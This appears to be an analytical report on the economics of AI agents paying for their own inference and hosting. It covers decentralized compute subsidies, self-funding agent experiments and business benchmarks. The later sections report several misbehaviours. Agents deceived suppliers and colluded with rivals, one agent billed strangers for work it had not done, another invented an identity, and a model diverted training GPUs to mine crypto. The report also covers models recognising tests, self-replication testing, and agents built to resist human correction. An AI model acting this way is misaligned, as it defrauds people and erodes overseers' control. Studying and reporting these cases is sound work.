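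Gaspar reports that the price of Chutes' subnet token was 78% below its April 2025 peak. The number of tokens miners receive each day doesn't rise when the price falls, so the same share of the work would have earned a miner 78% less than at the peak.

Customers' money may not reach those miners directly either. According to Gaspar, Chutes spends all or most of its revenue buying back its own tokens. The buybacks support the price at which miners sell. Under the old inflow rule, they could also attract more new TAO, so customer spending could increase the subsidy it was supposed to replace.

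### What Chutes would cost without the subsidy

For now, buyers benefit from low prices. In April 2026, Own Your Mind compared the prices of three models on Chutes and on Together.ai, a conventional inference company. Chutes was 24 to 70% cheaper. The prices are per million text tokens, with separate rates for input (the text a model reads) and output (the text it writes).

| Model | Input, Chutes | Input, Together.ai | Output, Chutes | Output, Together.ai |
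|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.38 | $0.50 | $1.72 | $2.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $0.27 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | $0.03 | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.30 |

Pine estimates that without emissions Chutes would have to charge 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as centralized sellers. It wrote that the cost advantage "inverts entirely", as quoted in AMBCrypto's *Why analysts believe Bittensor’s ‘income desert’ could trigger TAO rerating* (2026). The 1.6 figure comes from comparing a break-even price of about $1.41 per million text tokens at Chutes with $0.88 at Together.ai for the model Llama 70B.

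This result depends heavily on how much text Chutes processes. If Pine spread the $52 million over all of it, a price of $1.41 implies about 100 billion text tokens a day. Chutes claims 160 billion. Own Your Mind could verify only the traffic that passed through OpenRouter, which peaked at about 42 billion tokens a day on 7 February and had fallen to 6.8 billion by April.

The true volume might be around 30 billion text tokens a day. BlockEden.xyz says that OpenRouter supplies 20 to 25% of Chutes' traffic, which would make the total 27 to 34 billion. The subnet's revenue of $14,400 a day would then be about $0.42 to $0.53 per million text tokens, in line with its price list. At the claimed 160 billion a day, it would be $0.09. BlockEden.xyz also gives an all-time total of 9.1 trillion text tokens. Chutes would have processed that many in 57 days at the claimed rate, but it had been operating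 for more than a year.

In calculating its price, Pine also seems to assume that customers would have to replace the whole subsidy. Miners, who supply the machines, get only 41% of a subnet's tokens by default. The table below shows the break-even price per million text tokens if customers replace the whole subsidy and if they replace only the miners' share. It leaves out what customers already pay, which was less than 5% of the subsidy by Pine's figures.

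| Text tokens per day | Customers replace the whole subsidy | Customers replace only the miners' share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | $4.75 | $1.95 |
| 100 billion | $1.42 | $0.58 |
| 160 billion | $0.89 | $0.37 |

Chutes would be cheaper than Together.ai's $0.88 in two of these six cases, and about the same price in one other. The miners' share probably underestimates the cost, because it leaves out the owner, who runs the service, and the validators, who check the miners' work. The full subsidy probably overestimates it, because much of the validators' share goes to delegators who only supply capital. Pine's conclusion is likely right if the volume is near 30 billion. If Chutes' claim of 160 billion is right, the service might survive at ordinary market prices.

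Chutes has acknowledged that some of its prices were too low. In February 2026, it ended a free tier of 200 requests a day and removed four leading models from its cheapest subscription. It explained that heavy users were getting usage worth 56 to 324 times what they paid for their subscriptions, measured at its pay-as-you-go prices. An agent that runs all day would be a heavy user. Because the announcement was about heavy users, it doesn't establish that Chutes loses money on every customer, as Own Your Mind infers. A subscriber who sends two prompts a week may well be profitable.

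An agent can switch to another seller instead of paying the unsubsidised price, but it would lose its discount. Suppose the agent in the earlier example spends $0.50 on inference per attempt because it buys at half the usual price. At the usual price of $1, its break-even success rate would double from 2.5% to 5%. An agent that succeeded 5% of the time would then only break even on its work, and it would still owe rent on its server.

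### Will the discounts last?

Wu compares the subsidies to those Amazon, Microsoft and Google used to grow their cloud businesses before they were large enough to be profitable. A young network may reasonably do the same, but the comparison works only if growth makes the service cheaper to provide. A cloud company can spread the cost of its software and data centres over more customers. Chutes can spread its software costs too, but its miners buy or rent their own GPUs and need more of them as traffic increases.

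TAO Daily, which supports Chutes, says it has another advantage because it uses GPUs that would otherwise sit idle and so cost it almost nothing. Idle machines can be cheap at first, but their owners can rent them to someone else when demand rises, and Chutes would have to match that offer. Own Your Mind doubts that decentralised inference can be structurally cheaper at all, and says its real advantages are control over one's own computing and resistance to censorship.

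*Bittensor and TAO* raises a different objection to Pine, which is that nobody knows how many of Chutes' users would pay more, move to a competitor or stop if prices rose. Some may be there because they can't or won't pass an identity check elsewhere, and some may only be experimenting because it costs so little. The analysis suggests that 30 to 60% of the usage could disappear in the second case, but this is a hypothetical scenario and has not been measured. A buyer without an account, such as an agent without a sponsor, might stay after a price rise.

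Bittensor is next due to halve the 3,600 TAO it creates each day in about December 2029. The halving comes after the network has created 5.25 million TAO since the last one in December 2025, which takes 1,458 days at the current rate. *Bittensor and TAO* gives the same date, with a range of 2028 to 2030 because the network can reissue some of the TAO it collects in fees. Several accounts wrongly expect the halving sooner. Own Your Mind predicted it for around 14 December 2026, and Pine projected late 2026 or 2027.

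A fall in token prices could cut the subsidy much sooner, and the 78% drop in Chutes' token already has. An agent can't predict such a fall from a published schedule, so it should have a second seller ready and budget for that seller's price.

### Are any of the buyers AI agents?

No published figures for Akash, Render or Bittensor count AI agents separately from other buyers, let alone agents that spend their own earnings. Claims that agents are buying are based on patterns that have other explanations.

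Javed's annual review makes the strongest claim for Akash. In 2025, "deployments", or requests for machines, rose 466% to 3.1 million, while the number active at the end of the year fell 69% to 1,330. Javed reads this as a sign that AI agents are renting machines for single tasks and then releasing them. But nothing runs until a request becomes a lease, and new leases rose only 2.2%, to 126,025. At most about one request in 25 led to a lease, compared with more than one in five the year before. Agents renting machines for millions of short tasks would have needed millions of leases.

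Failed or automated requests could explain the difference. Javed mentions a spam attack in March 2025, which may account for some of these requests. A script that keeps requesting a machine nobody offers would produce the same pattern.

Free trials could also explain the short leases. In September 2025, Akash raised its trial credit for new customers from $10 to $100 and began closing trial workloads automatically after 24 hours, so a person trying the service would leave several short leases. If Akash counts trial credits as spending, some of the customer payments also came from Akash itself. The trial requires a bank card, so an agent couldn't easily use it without a sponsor.

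Agent software does run on Akash, and TokenPost reports that daily leases increased after Akash Agents launched on 26 March 2026. But a person supplies the access keys for each of these agents and pays the bills. On the ledger, an agent's lease looks the same as a lease for a person's website. These leases show demand from people who want agents, but they provide little evidence of whether an agent can support itself.

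Inference sales are even harder to attribute. AkashML's traffic on OpenRouter grew from 1.7 billion text tokens a day in early 2026 to at least 5 billion, according to AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT’s 17% rally*. At an illustrative price of $0.30 per million, 5 billion text tokens would bring in $1,500 a day. Osuri, Akash's co-founder, estimates that an agent uses 10 to 40 times as many text tokens as a person using AI directly. If so, a few agents could increase traffic a lot. But OpenRouter's customers pay OpenRouter, so AkashML's daily totals don't identify them.

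Livepeer attributes some of its growth to "agent-related workloads", which could include a company's video assistant as well as an agent with its own wallet. It doesn't report how many agents are involved or what share of fees comes from them.

A network could narrow the question without identifying anyone. It could publish how much of its revenue comes from wallets not funded by card payments or trial credits, and how much of that money the wallets had earned from customers elsewhere. These figures would still miss agents that pay through a company's account, and would include people who run businesses from a wallet. For x402, Hodge at least tried to separate agents from scripts. Wu lists the amount of agent activity among the things independent researchers still need to measure.

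## Agents set up to pay their own way

The ledgers of Akash, Render and Bittensor don't show which buyers are AI agents, and only a few agents and their owners have published their own accounts. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of work that combines AI agents with blockchains, places agents that pay for themselves from blockchain revenue in one of the emptiest parts of its classification.

### How Automaton runs

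On 17 February 2026, a developer known as Sigil announced Automaton as "the first AI that earns its existence". Automaton is open-source software from Sigil's company, Conway Research, and each installed copy is a separate agent. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, a person starts the program, names the agent and writes a "genesis prompt", its first instruction. The software then creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to get an API key for Conway Cloud, the company's hosting service, which is paid for from a crypto wallet.

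From then on, the agent runs in a loop. Each turn, the language model receives the agent's identity, balance and history. It then decides what to do, uses a tool (to run a command or make a payment, for example) and reads the result. A separate scheduled program checks the balance while the model is idle. The agent can edit its own code, apart from some protected files, and can start "child" agents with their own wallets.

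The agent's balance determines how it runs:

| Mode | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the best models and checks for work often |
| Low compute | Uses a cheaper model, checks less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Switching to a cheaper model lets an agent run for longer, but a low balance is a poor reason to switch. In the earlier example, an agent with a 5% success rate gains $0.50 per attempt on average. If a cheaper model cut the cost of an attempt by 90%, to $0.05, the agent would gain just as much with a success rate of 2.75%. An agent that can beat that rate with the cheaper model should have used it from the start. Below that rate, switching reduces the agent's income when it is already short of money.

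The software also includes a command that lets the creator add money, which makes the stopping rule less strict. An Automaton that is still running may be running on its creator's funds.

### Has an Automaton covered its costs?

No instance seems to have published accounts showing that it pays its own way. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch, but no earnings. The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many people tried the software, because one agent can create hundreds of others.

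*Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), an article signed by an agent called Fortune Cat, says the agent had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, or nearly ten days, and had started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. It had $7.61 left, but the article doesn't give a starting balance, so it's unclear how much the agent had spent. The article lists tips, paid services and research as ways to earn but doesn't state how much, if anything, the agent earned from them. It ends by asking readers for tips.

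The largest sums around Automaton came from speculation. Fans launched a token called CONWAY, which briefly had a market value above $11 million. Nancy reports that the token was said to pass part of its trading fees to Sigil. Any such fees would have gone to the creator, not to the agents.

Conway's control also goes beyond hosting. According to the crypto exchange OKX, its closed-source server controls the accounting and the checking of transactions.

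### Buterin's objection and the replies

Two days after the launch, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Sigil that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world. Feedback here means people seeing what an AI does and correcting it. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he thinks agents without this feedback currently produce "slop" instead of solving people's problems. He also expects the distance to raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* adds his point that many supposedly sovereign agents rely on centralized model companies.

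Automaton's design partly answers this by having customers provide the feedback. Its built-in rules forbid spam and fraud and let the agent survive only by doing honest work that others choose to pay for. In *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, COAI Research doubts that this is enough, because an agent in critical mode has the strongest motive to interpret its rules in its own favor, and payments from other agents don't show that the work is good for people. COAI Research accepts that current versions probably can't do serious harm.

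Others defended the project as an experiment. Nader Dabit, formerly of the crypto company Eigen Labs, argued that the industry learns by building strange things and letting the bad ones fail. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, thought telling people what not to build was futile and preferred to shape the platforms such agents run on. Christopher wanted more experiments of this kind, but in controlled settings, with the results used in research on the risks of unconstrained models.

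The case for experimenting with today's agents is fairly strong, because a program with $8 on one company's server is easy to stop. But its failure is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do under the same pressure, which is the most important part of Buterin's objection. Others can also learn from these experiments only if somebody publishes the results, and Automaton's users have published very few.

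### Small sales and larger bills

An agent called sami, writing as samiopenlife, has published two inconsistent accounts of its spending. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* multiplies 79 days by a budget of $30 a day to get its total. Three weeks earlier, *What $15 a Day Buys You* gave a budget of $15 a day and a total of $870 after 58 days. If the budget doubled on day 59, the 79-day total would be $1,500. If it stayed at $15, the total would be $1,185. These figures are based on budgets, so the agent may have spent less. The $50 it earned would cover between 2% and 4% of these 79-day totals.

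The $50 came from one client, who ordered a bot in the second week. After that, the programming site dev.to banned sami and the Japanese site Zenn suspended sami's account there. Neither gave a reason. NEAR Agent Market, where agents bid for jobs, rejected all of sami's bids. A person chose the daily budget, so sami wasn't paying its own bills even in the week it had income.

The best-documented case began in August 2026, when a developer in Poland gave an agent 21.5 USDC and a server and told it to pay for itself. According to *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* (2026), the wallet held 22.61 USDC a month later, a gain of 1.11. The balance grew only because the developer was paying for the server, at an estimated $10 a day. At that rate, a 30-day month costs $300, or about 270 times the agent's earnings, though the developer puts the shortfall at roughly 125 times.

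The agent's work seems to have been decent. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are tasks with a published reward, and none were rejected. It came first twice, once against 128 people. But it earned an average of only about two cents per submission. It also offered 12 tools on Apify, a marketplace for web software, but nobody used them.

The owner then checked demand on two marketplaces. On 21 August, the x402 registry had 15,155 listings and about $32,000 in sales over 30 days, close to the $32,900 that x402intel found on Base. One gift card seller accounted for 68% of the registry's sales, and the median listing earned two cents a month. OpenTask had 290 agents offering their services and had never recorded a contract. In terms of the earlier budget, this agent lacked paying jobs more than skill.

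Two other small businesses did little better. *30 days building with ClawdBot* reports that a person and an agent called Claw started more than 12 projects together and made one sale, for $47, against overheads of $411 a month. In *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, agenthustler reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet earned its first $6.74 after 41 days and more than 200 runs.

### Build or Die

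Build or Die ran dozens of agents on one platform, each set up to pay its own costs. Each agent received a goal, a starting balance, a Linux machine, a wallet, a web address and an email account, according to Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*. Every use of a model cost the agent money, and it stopped when its balance reached zero.

The site's showcase agent, theking, sold 49 calls to other agents on the platform in 26 days. At one cent per call, it earned 49 cents. Hosting started at $3 a month, or about $2.60 for 26 days, not including inference. The buyers' starting balances came from their owners or from the operator's sign-up credit. Sales between such agents only move that money around, so the agents couldn't all cover their costs by selling to one another.

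By mid-May 2026, build or die's *The Graveyard* listed 66 agents that had stopped. One, base-bridge, had run its loop 950 times without a caller. Another, annabot-nlp, had received five calls, all free. Owners had shut down some of the others early, so not every agent on the list failed as a business.

The operator nevertheless says in build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* that "many" agents earn money. That may be true if earning a few cents counts. build or die's *Live Bots* shows 14 running agents and 324 service calls. At one or two cents per call, the total would be less than $7 even if every caller had paid.

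Costs varied much more than income. The founder's launch post for build or die describes an agent that spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Another agent, meant to trade crypto, couldn't find its funds at first. Instead, it spent $0.47 building a trading-signals service priced at two cents a call, so it needed 24 sales to recover the cost. It emailed another agent to offer the service.

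The first season is now offline. Even an agent with money left would have stopped, unless somebody moved it elsewhere. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that operators can still shut down the machines an agent relies on.

### Famous agents and their crypto tokens

The agents with real money got it by attracting attention. The artist Andy Ayrey launched Truth Terminal in June 2024 as a chatbot with a Twitter account. According to *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), the chatbot asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin. Fans then launched a crypto token called GOAT, which reached a market value of $1 billion, and the agent ended up with tokens worth millions of dollars. Hu and colleagues write that it managed its own wallet, but according to the blockchain analysis company Arkham, people set the wallet up for it. Ayrey later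 considered putting its assets in a charitable trust with a human board.

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network that rents out enclaves, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes its design, in which each agent issues its own crypto token, promotes it on social media and uses the proceeds to rent machines from Phala. An agent whose token reaches a value of $500,000 may create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose token does not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, shuts down.

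The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all the descendants had stopped, but the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. The whole balance, if the agent could have spent it, would have paid for a $10-a-day server for 31 years. Hu and Rong write that the self-funding worked as designed, which makes this agent the best candidate for one that covered its costs over a stated period, but they don't report any computing bills.

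Spore.fun had more human help than its rules implied. Automated traders bought up newly launched tokens before ordinary buyers could, and the developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to stop them. The developers also kept a kill switch. Phala, whose team built Spore.fun, sold the agents their computing and so had an interest in their survival.

A similar but less reliable report concerns an agent called daimon111. The *Agent Survival Guide* says daimon111 had about $25,000 in unclaimed fees from trades in its crypto token. The guide's author was seeking a partnership with daimon111 at the time.

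### The accounts side by side

A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Agent | Starting money | Costs | Income | Length of run | Human help | Source of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune Cat | — | — | No figure; asks for tips | Over 230 hours | — | Conway Cloud |
| sami | Daily budget from a person | $1,185–2,370 | $50, one software job | 79 days | A person sets the budget | Model credits within that budget |
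| Polish developer's agent | 21.5 USDC from its owner | About $300 | 1.11 USDC, bounties | One month | Owner pays for the server | Server from its owner |
| Claw | — | $411 | $47, one product sale | 30 days | Human partner | Claude |
| agenthustler's agent | — | — | $6.74 | 41 days | — | Claude Sonnet and a small server |
| theking | Starting balance on the platform | At least $2.60, plus inference | About $0.49, calls from other agents | 26 days | Goal set by its owner | Build or Die's machines; models through OpenRouter |
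| Truth Terminal | $50,000 from Andreessen | — | Crypto tokens worth millions on paper | From June 2024 | People set up the wallet | — |
| Spore.fun's first agent | Buyers of its token | — | $114,072 balance, apparently from its token | 144 days | Developers' repairs; kill switch | Phala |

Spore.fun's agent and the Funding Agent are the only ones known to have rented computing from a decentralized network, and the Funding Agent is funded by donations. No agent is known to have bought from Akash, Render or Bittensor. Build or Die sent its agents' prompts through OpenRouter, according to its own *Autonomous AI Agents*. OpenRouter's many suppliers include AkashML, so some prompts may have reached Akash machines without the agents choosing Akash.

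The five agents that sold work or products took in about $105 over a combined 206 days, or 51 cents a day. That is about a tenth of the $5 daily fixed cost in the earlier example, which excludes inference. None of the eight reports a profit from trading, although the Bittensor developer Const says his group of agents' income came from trading. Gifts range from Fortune Cat's tips to Andreessen's $50,000, which Hu and colleagues call an investment although it bought no share in a business.

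Income from a crypto token tied to an agent's fame is harder to classify. The agent may have done something to earn it, since posting jokes that people enjoy is a kind of work. But the buyers mostly hope to resell the token, or treat it as a game. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that crypto enthusiasts see such purchases as "fun tokens" and don't much care if they lose the money. The market value of an agent's tokens also overstates what it could spend, because selling a large holding would push down the price. This income can't support many agents, since they all compete for the same attention, and 13 of Spore.fun's 14 agents failed.

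These eight aren't a fair sample of all attempts. Most people whose agent earns nothing never write about it, and the owner of a profitable agent might keep quiet to avoid competition. The Polish developer found that earlier projects had published one set of figures and stopped. Many of those who publish also want customers or money. Conway and Build or Die sell hosting, sami and Fortune Cat ask for money, and the Polish developer was applying for an $8,000 grant to continue the measurements.

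It also isn't always clear who wrote the accounts. A person can write a post and sign it with an agent's name, and an agent can invent figures. The Polish developer says that the agent drafted the grant application and that a person then cut and corrected it. That account is more credible than most because anyone can check the balance of the public wallet. But as its author points out, one agent's failure can't show whether the market is too small or the agent isn't good enough.

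### Why people build them

Hu and colleagues studied why people deploy such agents by interviewing 13 people who had done so and reviewing recordings of ten public talks. The main reason was trust. Interviewees worried less about an AI's mistakes than about people who might steal funds or change the rules. One said that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no person can suddenly sell off its crypto tokens. Others liked being able to check an agent's payments and votes on a public ledger.

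The sample was small and favourable to the idea. Hu and colleagues recruited known developers and people they recommended, and at least five of the 13 participants worked for companies that supply decentralized computing or other infrastructure. Even so, several participants doubted that existing agents were independent. One noted that the models and the platforms where agents interact are still centralized, and another said that most agents would collapse without outside data and model access.

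The motive of trust conflicts with Buterin's objection. If an agent is trustworthy because nobody can interfere with it, then nobody can correct it either. A kill switch would let someone stop the agent, but people would then have to trust whoever controls the switch, since that person has power over the agent and its money. One developer believed it was legally responsible for whatever its agent did because its team could decide whether the agent kept running, even though somebody else had launched the crypto token associated with the agent.

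## Tests of whether agents can earn more than they cost

A controlled test fixes the task, budget and scoring in advance and counts every attempt, unlike the accounts that agents and their owners choose to publish. Each of the main tests covers part of the problem, such as doing paid work, managing stock or finding customers.

### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents can do work that freelancers sell. Its 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, include animations, floor plans and product designs. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the finished work of a professional, who reported how long it took and what it cost. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the median cost was $200. The agent works alone, and three people then compare its work with the professional's.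 The agent succeeds if a majority of them think a reasonable client would accept its work.

In 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The highest published score is now 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects), which Claude Fable 5 reached in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model.

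These scores don't subtract the cost of inference, but the organizers publish the most an agent could spend on each project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original limit as $30. The last column of the table assumes the agent always spent the full amount.

| Agent | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Highest possible cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
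| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 |

Actual costs were probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the newer limits high enough that agents wouldn't reach them on too many projects. But the projects that agents complete successfully may be worth less than average. Manus's six successes had a combined price of $1,720, or an average of $287. If Fable 5's successes had the same average value, it would earn about $45 per attempt, so it would make a profit only if it typically used less than that of its $150. If they were worth the full $633 on average, it could spend up to $100.

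An agent could improve its odds by delivering only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25%. Even if the judge caught every good project, people would have rejected about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved, and more than half of those by Opus 4.8.

The RLI weakens the argument, based partly on METR's software tasks, that long jobs cost an agent too much. On the RLI's more varied projects, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a human needed increased. If an agent is as likely to succeed at a 30-hour job as at a three-hour one, the longer job is usually more profitable because it pays more. The evidence is thin, since even the best model had only 38 successes, but it suggests that an agent should choose jobs more by type than by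 length. The Center for AI Safety notes that models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly.

A high RLI score wouldn't show that an agent could run a freelance business. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that RLI's projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, and the agents didn't have to find clients.

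### A year with a simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can keep a small business going. The San Francisco start-up gives the model $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. If it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The model gets no human help, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

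GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard with $15,515, a profit of about $41 a day. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make much more, about $63,000.

It is less clear how much of the inference bill these balances include. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, says the instructions set a price of $100 per million text tokens of output. Andon Labs says a model outputs 60 to 100 million text tokens per run, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000. But a run has only 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model would have to write at least 10,000 text tokens per message. The total therefore probably includes text that the model reads, which would make the charge much smaller. Reading 100 million text tokens at an illustrative $5 per million would cost $500, which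 GPT-6 Astra could easily afford.

Models may also behave differently because they recognize that they are being tested. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. The model recalled details from the test's paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low rank might therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

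### Selling to real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops. In Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic, an agent could find suppliers, set prices and answer customers. The first phase lost money because of mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but the team changed the model, instructions, tools and roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in sales from seven real vending machines, and notes that this isn't profit.

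In 2026, Andon Labs signed a lease for a café in Stockholm and let an agent called Mona run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks, which is too short a period to judge a café, especially one that attracts press coverage for its AI manager.

A more demanding test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, in which agents invent their own businesses. Faisal (2026) describes the setup in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, card processing through Stripe, web hosting and email. The agents had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. They couldn't contact strangers to make sales, or sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

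All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18–254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95–503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130–311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said the model had concluded, based more on pessimism than on data, that doing nothing would be most profitable. Faisal reports that Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service. The refusal is reasonable for an agent that can't legally make contracts, but it makes running a business much harder.

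Fable 5.2's results are more informative because it found some customers. It took in $698, or about $63 per sale. Its revenue and losses together imply that it spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale. It would have needed to sell roughly two and a half times as much to break even on the same spending.

The losses probably leave out most of the cost of inference. Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, which leaves only $24 for everything else over 77 hours. Inference was by far the largest expense in a similar test that counted it, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Together, they earned nothing in 72 hours and spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on inference, or about $133 a day per agent.

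Most of these agents chose to sleep more than half the time. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

Starting with an existing product didn't make an agent profitable in an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The agent took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to grow it. It gained five users and no new revenue, while its money fell from $350 to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, and the other $347.50 was probably mostly the cost of inference.

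The contrast with Vending-Bench comes largely from how agents get customers. In the simulation, people walk past the machine and buy according to the season, the weather and the price. In MMM-Bench, a new website has no passers-by, so an agent must pay for advertising before it knows whether anyone wants the product. It also has only three days, and many human founders would lose money in that time too. These tests are better evidence that agents can't make a quick profit than that they would fail over a year.

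### Earning text tokens to stay alive

In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a post on his blog Inverted Passion, the technology writer Paras Chopra describes two runs of an agent that had to earn money to keep running. The agent had a computer, email, web search and an empty Bitcoin wallet. It could buy a million text tokens for every $100 it earned, and would "die" if it ran out of tokens. It started one run with 10,000 text tokens and the other with a million. To avoid harming anyone, Chopra had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, invent every web page and reply the agent saw.

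Neither agent earned anything. The one with less to spend gave up on ideas it couldn't afford and refused to cheat. The other explored more widely and submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip, but nobody in the simulation approved them. It also invented a name, date of birth and address for a site that asked for its real identity. It was still looking for work when it reached Chopra's limit of 50 turns.

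With only two runs, the difference in honesty could be due to chance. Both agents also suspected that their world was simulated, and telling a later agent that its world was real only made it more suspicious. Chopra charged the agents $100 per million text tokens, far more than the $1.72 per million that Chutes charged for output from Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. The poorer agent started with $1, enough for 10,000 tokens, and could have kept looking for work much longer at market prices.

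The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tested the separate skills a model would need to copy itself, including getting money and compute. Leading models could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. Those models are now old, and buyers on Akash's blockchain don't face these checks. Agents have also taken compute without paying for it, as when a model in training at Alibaba diverted GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

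### How rivals reduce the profit

In most of these tests, agents do not compete with each other. Vending-Bench Arena is an exception because it puts several models' vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares six solo runs per model with four games in which the three models competed.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against two rivals | Difference |
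|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition from only two rivals cut the models' combined balance by 22%. An agent that sells an easily copied service online could have hundreds of rivals, including people who use the same models.

Prices for small freelance jobs already show some of this pressure. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork told investors AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the RLI's median project. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, but the average contract paid 13% less. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that their project prices are too low because they didn't adjust them for inflation, but the prices for small jobs may now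 be too high.

The market isn't shrinking everywhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. These jobs might pay an agent better, but they may require more discussion with the client, which the RLI excludes.

### Refusals and disputes

The tests with real money gave agents banking and card services that an agent without a sponsor would struggle to get. MMM-Bench supplied bank accounts and card processing, and Bottleneck Labs' app business had a current account and a virtual Visa card. An agent with only a crypto wallet would have to persuade customers to pay in crypto tokens. Customers couldn't reverse those payments, which would protect the agent's income but give them a good reason to avoid an unknown seller. Some websites also turn agents away, as sami found.

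A simulation can also reward behaviour that would cause trouble in a real business. Andon Labs found all three models in its September test deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. In a July game, Claude Opus 5 colluded with its competitors, according to TechFeed. A real supplier could stop delivering, warn others or sue the agent's owner. None of these tests runs long enough in the real world to show how much repeated disputes would cost.

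### Can open-weight models keep up?

An agent can run its own model on Akash only if the model is open-weight, but most of the tests use closed models. None of the 15 entries on Scale Labs' RLI leaderboard is open-weight, nor are any of the three models in MMM-Bench. Vending-Bench 2 offers the best comparison of open and closed models. GLM-5.2, its highest-ranked Chinese model, finished with $8,314, or 54% of GPT-6 Astra's balance. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, has usually released the weights of its models.

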